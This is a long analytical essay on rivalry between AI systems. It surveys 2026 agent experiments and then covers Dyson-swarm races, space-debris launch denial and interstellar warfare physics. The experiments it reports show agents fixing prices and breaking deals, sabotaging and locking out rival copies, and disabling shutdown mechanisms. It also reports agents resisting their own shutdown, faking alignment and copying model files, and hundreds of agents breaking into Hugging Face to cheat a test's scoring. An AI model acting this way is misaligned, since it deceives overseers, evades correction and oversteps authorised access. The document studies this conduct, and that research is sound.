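Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gives each model a simulated vending machine business with $500 and a year to make money. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Unlike players in a war game, they don't start as enemies. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. The models knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which ones.

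Sol, an AI model running a vending machine, proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, and its rivals agreed. Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026). The drinks cost the models $1.50 each. If customers always bought from the cheapest machine, Sol would have gone from a third of the sales at a profit of 65 cents each to all of the sales at 64 cents, nearly tripling its profit until the others responded. This is a small example of a commitment problem, in which each side can gain by breaking an agreement. Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

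These results come from a single round, so Sol's narrow lead over Opus 5 means little. The $11,182 that some news reports gave as Opus 5's balance is actually its average over five runs without competitors. Andon Labs also set the models' goal and measured success only by the final balance. TechRepublic cautions that a simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business.

Claude's behaviour in this test has changed quickly from one version to the next. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted in May, found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often and showed none of the deception of earlier versions, but also earned less. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier ones.

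Training seems to explain at least part of this misconduct. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced it to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. The misconduct disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Teaching a model to avoid exploitation may therefore have made it more willing to exploit others, a result that resembles the security dilemma.

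Competing AI agents can also start cooperating at their customers' expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler market in which three to eight Claude agents bought the same goods at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

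Agents that make deals also need to recognise false claims. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a Claude agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often that source lied, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models may therefore be harder to deceive, but the test made lies easier to catch than they would be in a war. The sources' reports overlapped, so an honest report would eventually contradict a false one, whereas a system estimating a rival's secret weapons may have no second source to check the first against.

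### Copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic set up something closer to a real conflict by giving three copies of the same model tasks that they couldn't all complete. The copies shared a computer, and each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested and observed each run for four hours.

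With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other, though nobody had told them to attack anything. They locked each other out of the computer, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own code.

In most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one copy forced out the others or the fight never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of these truces, the agents recognised that they had received conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

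The truces are the best evidence so far that AI systems can stop a fight they started, but several features of the experiment made peace easier. Copies of one model probably have similar values and ways of reasoning, while rival developers' systems might not. The copies could also refer the dispute to a person with authority over all of them, but two hostile states have no such person above them. A LessWrong post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, also raises doubt about whether Mythos 5 learned to make truces by itself or Anthropic trained it to cooperate.

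Anthropic found that its Mythos models often locked out the other copies first and made peace afterwards. That was harmless here because the winner could let the others back in. In the lag-attack-defence model, an attack permanently disempowers its victim, so making peace afterwards wouldn't reverse the damage. Greater ability made the Mythos models quicker to use force, and Anthropic concludes that ability and willingness to cooperate don't necessarily increase together.

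In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by agreeing to test which language's version performed best, and the losers accepted the result. This is much like the trial war that some forum writers have proposed, and it has the same weaknesses. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and worried that the others would notice. The losers gave way although nothing appears to have forced them to, perhaps because they had little at stake in a user's choice of programming language. By conceding, they also abandoned their users' instructions, which a government might not forgive in a system meant to defend it.

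Similar agents can also fail together. When Anthropic let Claude agents talk during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Thinking alike helped them predict each other, but also led them all to make the same mistake.

### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers all sometimes acted to protect another model, although their users had given them no such goal. They deliberately made errors, disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to share their overseers' aims and copied a model's files elsewhere. If AI systems generally wanted to get rid of other AI systems, they should instead have been willing to let people shut those systems down.

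The researchers aren't sure why. Fortune (2026) reports that the models may be imitating a human instinct to protect others, which they could have learned from human writing. The researchers also suggest a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

This is some evidence that language models aren't naturally hostile to other AI systems. But a model that protects a peer in a test has little to lose, and it might still attack one that interfered with its task, as the copies in Anthropic's experiment did. A tendency to protect other AI systems might also lead models to side with each other against people.

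*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that models facing shutdown or replacement in test scenarios have sometimes acted against the people responsible. We can't infer from this whether an older version of a model would attack its successor.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated in a real attack, rather than a simulated one, when they broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

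About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat. Some agents ended their own attempts at the test to gather information for the others.

All of these agents came from OpenAI. An internal model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The incident therefore shows that one developer's agents can cooperate on a large attack that nobody ordered, but it isn't evidence of how they would treat a rival developer's agents. They targeted a company's computers and weren't trying to disable another AI system.

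The investigation was also limited to about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from one week, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well the company's safeguards had worked. Anderson adds that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Ordinary agents under supervision might have behaved differently.

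Some of the OpenAI agents in the incident reasoned that they should continue because others were already taking part. Each side in a war between AI systems might consist of thousands of agents. If they copy each other's decisions in this way, an attack begun by a few could grow before their sponsor notices.

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more likely to defer to each other. He thinks training agents only to cooperate may encourage them to collude, while training them to compete may encourage them to exploit and fight each other. A developer that tried to prevent another July incident by making its agents less cooperative might therefore make conflict more likely.

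### Whether any system has attacked a rival for its own ends

No test published by August 2026 appears to have found an AI system attacking a rival developer's system for a goal of its own. Researchers set the goals in Payne's war games and in the vending machine competition. The copies in Anthropic's translation experiment chose to attack, but did so to complete tasks people gave them.

The nearest case may be an accident described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Several Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems, and a faulty set-up sometimes made them share files and a usage limit on a service. Many shut down other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, some by disguising their programs or launching decoys.

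Omohundro's argument predicts this kind of behaviour, but this was one incident with copies of one model. Some of the agents wrongly blamed automatic safety filters for the shutdowns, so they may not have known they were in a fight. Others may have seen the extra copies as an error to fix, much as a person closes a program that has opened twice.

Experiments in which researchers give AI systems their goals are still relevant to wars that begin with a sponsor's instructions, such as an order to protect a country's networks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system would start a war that no sponsor wanted.

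The lack of a clear case is only slightly reassuring, because few people have looked for one. Developers publish a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. In August 2026, Anderson found that the only multi-agent test in these reports was Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic ability tests for Opus 5.

A more informative experiment would bring together systems from different developers and give them a real opportunity both to disable each other and to reach a settlement. They would compete over something each had shown it valued without being told to. Even then, researchers couldn't offer permanent control of the world as a prize, and a system that shares a test computer peacefully might act differently if it could win such control.

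## Competition for the solar system

If rival AI systems reached a stalemate on Earth, expansion into space could break it, because almost all the energy within reach is there. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 19 trillion times the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output reaches Earth. A system that captured even a small share of the rest could run far more computers and factories than all its rivals on Earth, even if it had been weaker before.

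Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could use the resources of the solar system to outgrow and dominate the others without military action. But a rival that expected this would have a reason to attack early, because once the leader controlled most of the Sun's energy, nothing could make it keep a promise to share. This is Fearon's commitment problem on a much larger scale.

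### How a Dyson swarm would grow

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how an automated industry could build a Dyson swarm from Mercury. Machines would mine the planet, shoot the material into space with electromagnetic launchers, and turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun. The mirrors would focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells, which would beam power back to Mercury for more mining, so each batch of mirrors would speed up production of the next.

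The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching material, and that half the material is suitable for collectors. They also assume that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. On these figures, the panels supply about 3 gigawatts, as much as a few large nuclear reactors. In five years, they could power the launch of enough material for roughly 700 square kilometres of mirrors.

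In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong describes how building the collectors would look from outside. Nothing seems to happen for five years, because the first material is still being moved into place. Power then rises sharply when the first generation of collectors starts working, and again with the second. He guesses that the world could set up the first square kilometre in about 15 years if everyone wanted to.

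Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass disappearing in the last four years. JordanStone, an EA Forum writer who works on space governance, estimates that the whole swarm would take about 36 years, presumably because the last material would still need five years of processing. A complete shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun would cover about 42,000 trillion square kilometres. Growing to that size from one square kilometre takes about 55 doublings, or one every eight months on average. After 45 doublings, with four fifths of the time gone, the swarm would be only a thousandth complete.

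Armstrong and Sandberg call their method "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build, so their schedule isn't a forecast. Heat may be a serious obstacle, as thequantummilkman argues in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the work also left that much heat in the planet, mostly during the last four years, Mercury's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away. The assumed amount of heat is modest, since the plan spends nine times as much energy on processing and waste as on launching.

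JordanStone thinks nobody is likely to dismantle Mercury and expects a builder to mine asteroids instead. Asteroids would be easier to cool because they have far more surface area for their mass, and they could well supply enough material. If the mirrors were iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, a complete shell would need about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, not counting the supports, and the asteroid belt holds several times that.

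Other plans are much slower. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* describes 5.5 billion satellites, built on Mars, that would match humanity's 2019 power use of 18.35 terawatts within fifty years of the start of construction. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would produce trillions of times as much power in less time. A contest over the Sun would be fast only if factories could build more factories with little human help, and no existing industry can do that.

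### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

JordanStone divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. The first is over Earth's resources, and someone might win it with the most powerful AI or with self-replicating machines. If nobody does, competition moves to the Sun, where a Dyson swarm could decide it. If several powers still share control after that, they compete for the galaxy. He guesses, without using a model, that the competition has a 70% chance of ending at the first stage, a 30% chance of ending at the second, and almost no chance of reaching the third.

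He discounts the galaxy because he thinks whoever controls the Sun can stop others from leaving. Suppose one power sends a ship to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while another stays behind to build a swarm. Without a swarm of its own, the first power has to push its ship with comparatively weak lasers or carry fuel, and the trip could take around a century. The power that stayed could block the lasers, and a ship that relied on them to slow down would fly past its destination. Meanwhile, the swarm could launch faster ships to thousands of stars.

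The contest over the Sun might begin as ordinary business. In JordanStone's example, one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining after advanced AI arrives in 2030. One of them starts making solar panels from what it mines and uses their power to mine more. By the time others react, it is five years ahead. He thinks companies could start building a swarm of solar panels between 2035 and 2060.

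Data centres in orbit could be an earlier step. Leicht, in *Escape velocity*, suggests that by 2031 Earth may no longer be the best place to build data centres. He points out that plans for stopping a runaway AI tend to involve sending troops to a data centre or cutting its power, which is much harder in orbit. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* notes that computers in orbit might be safer from theft of an AI system's files but more exposed to physical attack. It also raises the possibility that only SpaceX could launch them in large numbers. A sponsor in that position would have an advantage in space before anyone had built a swarm.

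### What a head start is worth

If two industries grow at the same rate and one starts earlier by a time *t*, it stays ahead by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*),

where *d* is the time each takes to double in size. JordanStone estimates that a first mover's collectors would cover 80 times their original area after four years of feedback. That is 6.3 doublings, or one about every 7.6 months.

| Doubling time | Lead of one month | Lead of six months | Lead of one year |
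|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.01 times | 1.07 times | 1.15 times |
| 7.6 months | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A one-year lead could therefore mean a modest advantage or an overwhelming one. The doubling time matters more than anything else in the estimate, and it's easy to get wrong. In a reply to a commenter, JordanStone calls the five-year construction time in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan "essentially the doubling time". But doubling every five years for 36 years would turn one square kilometre of collectors into only about 150 square kilometres, far too little for a swarm. The plan works because each generation of collectors is far more than twice as large as the one before.

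Growth isn't perfectly regular either. JordanStone estimates a 150-fold increase after five years, which means the collectors don't quite double in the fifth year. The formula is best read as a rough guide to how quickly a lead compounds.

He also writes that if a company spent $500 million to start a swarm and a rival noticed four years later, the rival would have to spend 80 times as much, or $40 billion, to catch up immediately. Even with the money, it might not be able to build and launch that much equipment in time.

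A threefold advantage wouldn't necessarily be decisive, though. If both industries kept growing until they had claimed all the sunlight, the leader would have three quarters of it and the follower one quarter, which is almost 5 trillion times the energy humanity uses now. That could be enough for a follower with modest goals. But the leader might try to take more than three quarters by using its larger energy supply to attack the follower before all the sunlight was claimed.

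JordanStone says that a thousandth of a swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth, but a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 19 billion times human power use. He doesn't show how he got the lower number. It may come from multiplying 19 billion by Armstrong and Sandberg's two fractions, a third and a tenth, which gives a little over 600 million, though the tenth is only the share of power that goes into launching material. It may instead be the figure for a complete swarm, which would supply about 700 million times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth if it turned a third of the Sun's output into useful power. His conclusion holds either way, because even a millionfold lead would be enough.

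### Hiding a swarm and blocking a rival's light

Growth would protect a first mover best if nobody noticed it in time to respond. JordanStone suggests that a builder could pose as an asteroid mining company for years. Its collectors might be only millimetres thick and almost invisible edge-on, or it could work on the far side of the Sun, where glare would hide it from Earth. He puts the chance that someone could hide such a project at only about 20%, and he doesn't think it would stay hidden for long.

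Even that may be too high. A collector has to face the Sun to be useful, so it can't stay edge-on to Earth throughout its orbit, and it gives off heat in every position. A rival could also put a telescope away from Earth. The purpose of the work would be easier to hide than the work itself, because a mining company has an innocent reason to build solar panels.

A first mover could also lose its advantage to someone with a better design. Collectors closer to the Sun shade those further out, and they need less material to do it, since a shell at half the distance has a quarter of the area. Each side therefore has a reason to build inside the other's orbit. JordanStone expects this race to end only where the collectors would melt or getting rid of their heat would take too many resources. A black sheet facing the Sun at Mercury's distance would settle at about 260 °C. At a quarter of that distance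 it would reach almost 800 °C, hot enough to melt aluminium.

He takes this as a reason to doubt that several powers could share the Sun for long. Sunlight is easy to divide, so by Fearon's reasoning the two sides should be able to agree on shares. But either could later break the agreement by building closer to the Sun, leaving the other side with less energy to fight back.

Sharing the solar system would also require rival AIs to cooperate on traffic. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) notes that collectors covering every direction must move at very different velocities, and that only a limited number of belts can fit around a star without crossing. Collectors from two hostile swarms could hit each other at many kilometres a second. This might encourage a treaty, because each side would need to know the other's orbits to protect its own collectors. However, a deliberate collision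 would also be easy to pass off as an accident.

### Whether anyone would get far enough ahead

Commenters on JordanStone's post objected that rivals wouldn't wait. If several groups had self-replicating machines, each would know that a year's delay could be fatal, so they would all start at about the same time. One commenter compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. They also thought Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable was too slow, because an industry that started at a million tonnes and doubled every month could dismantle Mercury in about four years. Faster growth would leave a late starter further behind, but it would also give every group a stronger reason to start on time.

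JordanStone replies that a weaker power could still overtake the leader by investing in space while the leader concentrated on Earth. He thinks a country might manage this if it already had mines and factories in space, if its rivals were too busy fighting for survival to spare the resources, or if it accepted harm to its economy and security that others wouldn't. A surprise is plausible in these circumstances, but only if the leader overlooks something that both its AI system and its spies would be watching for.

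The contest might also be over before it reached space. Power use on Earth could double about 13 times before it equalled all the sunlight that reaches the planet. If a leader doubled its power every six months and a follower every year, the leader would complete 13 doublings in six and a half years. It would then be about 90 times as strong as the follower without having left Earth. JordanStone accepts that this could happen and is open to the idea that space won't matter much. He says that even if he had a swarm run by a less capable AI, he would fear a superintelligence on Earth more than Earth's whole economy.

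The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. A commenter pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that small, underfunded groups are working on separate parts of it. The commenter compared the gap between these groups and a self-replicating industry in space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. Closing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which everyone would notice. Advanced AI might develop the technology much faster, but the first large factories would still need launches from Earth, which are easy to see.

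Together these objections make a secret takeover by a minor power unlikely. They count less against an open race between two or three strong powers, where a lead of a few months could still decide the outcome if growth were fast enough.

### Whether defensive systems have to expand too

An AI system built to protect people might stay on Earth because its sponsor told it to. A sponsor such as a police force or an army may have no authority to colonise space, and its leaders may not want to. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that this could be fatal, because a hostile system that escaped into space could use the resources there to build a weapon that nothing on Earth could stop, such as a laser with a beam wider than the planet.

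The post argues more generally that if control of resources can give someone a decisive strategic advantage, defenders must use enough of those resources to defeat any weapon an enemy could make from the rest. A similar rule would apply to undiscovered science. The post presents these rules as reasons to pause AI development, or to put defensive systems under organisations willing to expand.

A reader replied that anything in space is fragile, and that a thin mirror large enough to threaten Earth might collapse if a far cheaper projectile hit it. The post's author tended to agree but answered that an attacker could build further away. The reader also accepted that the advantage would shift to space once a swarm produced far more energy than Earth could.

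How long this would take depends on the doubling time. A seed of 3 gigawatts needs almost 13 doublings to match humanity's present power use, which would take about eight years at 7.6 months per doubling, or just over a year at one month per doubling. During that time, a defender on Earth could destroy the whole industry with a few well-aimed missiles if it knew where the industry was and what it was for.

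So the rule seems too strict. A defender doesn't need to own half the asteroids if it can watch them all and stop a hostile industry while it is small. But watching the whole solar system and striking quickly would probably require bases in space, so staying entirely on Earth would still be risky. Those bases would create a security dilemma, because a rival would see armed bases as the start of an attempt to take control and would find it hard to check the owner's assurances.

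### Shutting rivals out

A first mover could also try to keep everyone else on the ground. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse considers a power that sends self-sufficient machines into space and then fills low orbits with debris. Rockets that tried to follow would have to pass through it. The number of dangerous collisions to expect on one launch is

*nσvT*,

where *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, *σ* is the area of the rocket that they could hit, *v* is their speed relative to the rocket, and *T* is the time it spends among them. If the expected number is *E*, the chance of getting through is *e*^(−*E*).

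At present, *E* is about 0.0000005, or one lost rocket in two million launches, because a rocket crosses the crowded region in about eight minutes. The table uses Moorhouse's pessimistic figures, in which every fragment that hits a rocket destroys it. The last column shows the results if shielding stopped 99% of those fragments.

| Debris in low orbit | Expected collisions per launch | Chance of getting through | With 99% effective shielding |
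|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accidental build-up | 0.25 | 78% | 99.8% |
| 6,000 tons released on purpose | 10 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 60,000 tons released on purpose | 100 | Practically zero | 37% |

About 40 flights of SpaceX's Starship could carry 6,000 tons, and Moorhouse estimates that either amount could cost a few billion dollars or less by about 2040. He stresses that these are worst cases, which assume debris of the most destructive size, around a millimetre across. In practice, an attacker might need 10 to 1,000 times as much. Rockets could also carry shields, in which a thin outer sheet breaks a fast particle into a cloud that a second layer can absorb. Moorhouse expects the shields to add a lot of weight, but a manageable amount.

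Other powers would also respond. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to damage, and rivals could send up their own machines before debris blocked the way. A power strong enough to hold off everyone else on Earth could probably have taken control of Earth directly. Spreading the debris from a base on the Moon would avoid some of these problems, but loose rock thrown from there wouldn't settle into a low orbit unless something slowed it down. Moorhouse estimates that using the atmosphere as a brake would take three to six months and would probably lose most of the material.

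In the comments under Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse says he now thinks deliberately created debris matters much less to long-term strategy than he had expected. He seems right to doubt a permanent blockade, but a temporary one could still be enough, since an industry that doubled every month would grow 64-fold while its rivals waited six months for better shields. The paper also leaves open whether there are better ways to stop launches. Armed forces have probably studied how to shoot down missiles while their engines are burning, and the same weapons might work against rockets bound for space.

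### What space law permits

No current law clearly forbids a company from building a Dyson swarm. JordanStone considers it legal and points to precedents for each step. Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx brought back asteroid material, and few objected when the space agencies treated it as theirs. American law and the Artemis Accords, principles that the United States has agreed with other countries, let companies mine asteroids. The Parker Solar Probe already collects energy in orbit around the Sun.

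The main international agreement, the Outer Space Treaty, bars nations from appropriating outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way. JordanStone acknowledges that many people think this already bans mining. Forethought describes the American position on private extraction as very permissive and says it is unclear which private uses would break the treaty. Collecting a few grams of asteroid dust is a weak precedent for taking most of the Sun's light, but the treaty doesn't specify where the limit lies.

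Forethought suggests settling the rules before they matter. States could ban claims above a certain size or require international approval for them. They could also agree on limits that take effect only later, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept these delayed limits more easily because they wouldn't be restricted today.

A threshold of 1% might leave very little time. If the space economy doubled every 7.6 months while Earth's stood still, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to equal it in a little over four years. If it doubled every month, this would take less than seven months. Governments would need inspectors and a way to enforce the limit before it took effect, because a company or an AI system about to outgrow every state on Earth would have little reason to obey a court.

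## War between stars and galaxies

If nobody wins sole control of the Sun, rival AI systems could settle different stars and eventually different galaxies. Beren Millidge, who doubts that any system will gain a decisive lead on Earth, imagines a war between galaxies in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). The two sides are equally strong AI civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each can use the energy of its whole galaxy and has nothing left to invent, and neither can send anything faster than light.

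Millidge concludes that such a war would be *defence-dominant*, meaning that defending would take far fewer resources than attacking successfully. An attacker could devastate a careless rival but would be very unlikely to wipe out a prepared one, and it would probably use more energy than it could gain by conquest. Millidge isn't a physicist and warns that he may have details wrong. Several of his figures need correcting, but most of his conclusion holds.

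### Lasers

A Dyson swarm could turn the starlight it collects into a laser beam, which would strike without warning. Millidge supposes that an attacker combines beams from across its galaxy and focuses 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, on a target a few hundred kilometres across. Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules. The beam would supply this in about 2 milliseconds, not the 10 microseconds Millidge gives, though the error doesn't affect his argument.

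A more serious problem is focusing the beam. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) makes the general point that a weapon has to deliver its energy densely enough to do damage, and that most weapons fail at this over intergalactic distances. Even a perfect laser beam spreads as it travels. Its radius at the target is about

*r* = 1.22*λL*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *L* is the distance and *D* is the width of the aperture, the lens or mirror that sends the beam out. Millidge mentions apertures thousands of kilometres across. At a wavelength of one thousandth of a millimetre, a 1,000 km aperture would spread the beam to a radius of 29 million km. That is about 0.2 AU, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To keep the radius down to 300 km, the attacker would need an aperture of about 0.65 AU, almost 100,000 times as wide.

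*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, uses the same formula and rightly objects that Millidge's aperture is far too small. But the aperture it proposes, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, is 1,000 to 10,000 times too large for this purpose and would focus the beam to a radius of less than 300 metres.

A civilisation that builds Dyson swarms may be able to make an aperture of 0.65 AU, since a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would be about 0.77 AU across. The swarm's collectors would have to act as a single lens, matching their light waves to within a fraction of a wavelength, and nobody knows whether that can be done on such a scale. But the attacker might not need such a narrow beam. If the 10³⁵ watts were spread over a radius of 0.2 AU, the Earth would still receive enough energy to blow it apart in about half a day.

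The critic also objects that lasers across a galaxy couldn't coordinate during a battle, because a signal takes up to 100,000 years to cross it. That delay would matter if the lasers had to react to events, but for a surprise attack on fixed targets, the attacker could set a schedule long in advance and let each star's swarm aim its own beam.

The best defence against lasers is to move. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but probably not a habitat that changes course at random. Millidge therefore advises a cautious civilisation to live in billions of mobile habitats, fuelled by hydrogen taken from stars.

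The attacker could respond by widening the beam to cover every place where the habitat might be. If the habitat changes its speed by *v* just after the attacker's last view of it, then after a time *t* it could be anywhere within a distance *vt*. A beam of power *P* that covers this whole area has an intensity of

*P* / (π*v*²*t*²).

The table gives this intensity in watts per square metre, ignoring gravity. It assumes that an attacker at a neighbouring star has the entire output of one Sun, and that an attacker in Andromeda has 10³⁵ watts. For comparison, sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun is about 1,360 watts per square metre.

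| Change in the habitat's speed | Attacker 4 light years away | Attacker in Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre a second | 1.9 billion | 1.3 million |
| 100 metres a second | 190,000 | 130 |
| 10 kilometres a second | 19 | 0.01 |

A change in velocity of about 30 metres a second would make the beam from Andromeda weaker than sunlight. The habitat would need a change of about 1,200 metres a second against the nearer attacker. Some of today's spacecraft can make either change, so moving is an easy defence, though it is harder when the enemy is close.

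The critic points out that scattered habitats give off as much heat as crowded ones, so they would be equally visible, but their heat only shows the attacker where they used to be. Millidge suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but the critic rightly objects that its gravity bends light around it and can focus the beam on whatever is hiding there.

### Relativistic projectiles

A *relativistic projectile* is an object launched at a large fraction of the speed of light to destroy its target by impact. It takes far more energy than a laser beam to do the same damage, but it can carry sensors and small engines, which let it locate its target's current position as it approaches and steer towards it.

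The projectile is slower than light, so a defender can see it coming. By the formula given earlier, *D/v* − *D/c*, the longest possible warning is:

| Speed of the projectile | From one light hour away | From 4 light years | From 2.5 million light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 1 hour | 4 years | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 5 months | 280,000 years |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 2 weeks | 25,000 years |

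Millidge gives 250,000 years of warning for a projectile from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light, which is slightly too low. That error matters much less than the difference between the columns. A defender with 280,000 years could rebuild its whole civilisation before the projectile arrived, while one with five months might not be able to move even one large habitat out of danger.

These figures assume that the defender sees the launch. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, considers an uncrewed probe flying towards the Earth at 12% of the speed of light. If it came from four light years away and we saw it leave, we would have 29 years' warning. If we missed the launch, Korhonen estimates that a telescope as good as Hubble might not detect the probe until 12 to 24 hours before impact. It would hit with about 22 times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal. An attacker could also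 keep its projectiles cold and dark. Millidge expects a defender to place telescopes and outposts far beyond the edge of its galaxy, and perhaps to use clouds of dust that would damage projectiles and light them up.

Once the defender has found a projectile, it can deflect it instead of destroying it. A laser could blind the projectile's sensors and burn off some of its surface, pushing it off course so that it would almost certainly miss everything. The critic doubts that this would take little energy, and estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile aside at 25 metres a second would take about 10²⁰ joules. But at 90% of the speed of light, the projectile carries more than 10²⁶ joules, all of which the attacker had to supply. Even by the critic's estimate, the defender would use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

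The critic's example also makes the defender's task look too easy. It allows about 4,000 seconds to push the projectile aside, the time the projectile takes to travel one light hour. But light from the projectile takes an hour to reach the defender, who then has only 400 seconds left to act. The push would have to be at least ten times as strong, raising what the defender spends to about a hundred-thousandth of what the attacker spends.

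An attacker could also break each projectile into thousands of pieces. This wouldn't greatly increase the energy needed to deflect them, since their total mass would be the same, but the defender would have to track and hit every piece that threatened something. The defender could therefore run out of time or tracking capacity long before running out of energy.

A faster projectile would give less warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a ship so fast that, over a journey of one light year, its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. Even from Andromeda, it would give only about four days' warning. But each kilogram would take over 7,000 times as much energy to launch as at 90% of the speed of light, and the ship could hardly steer, so it would lose a projectile's main advantage over a laser. Time on board would pass so slowly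 that, in a year of travel, its engines could run for less than an hour, enough to move it less than 50,000 km sideways.

### Invasion fleets

To take territory instead of just destroying it, an attacker has to send something that can slow down. A rocket has to carry the fuel for this with it. If it travels at speed *v* and its exhaust leaves at speed *u*, its mass before braking divided by its mass afterwards is

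((1 + *v*/*c*) / (1 − *v*/*c*))^(*c*/2*u*).

To slow from half the speed of light to a stop, a ship with an exhaust speed of 10% of the speed of light needs about 240 tons of fuel for every ton it delivers (3⁵ = 243). To stop from 90% of the speed of light, it needs about 2.5 million tons (19⁵).

As the critic points out, a magnetic sail could slow the ship without fuel by dragging against the thin gas in space. But a sail heats the gas around it and a braking rocket points its exhaust at its destination, so both give off a great deal of energy. Millidge thinks a large fleet might take thousands of years to slow down and would be obvious throughout. It would then face a defender with all its factories nearby, while its own supplies were millions of light years away.

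This argument works less well for small invaders. A one-kilogram probe that took a thousand years to brake from 90% of the speed of light would give off about 4 megawatts on average, about the output of a large wind turbine. That could be very hard to see from thousands of light years away. If the probe could build copies of itself, the attacker might need to send only one.

Millidge expects an attacker to use such probes late in a war. The attacker would first fire lasers and projectiles timed to arrive together, continue the bombardment for perhaps millions of years, and then send probes through gaps in the defences to build new weapons close to their targets. A probe would give off much more heat once it started mining and building, so the defender would have to watch its whole territory for that heat and attack quickly. This would take a lot of resources but seems possible, at least until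 bombardment has destroyed much of the warning system.

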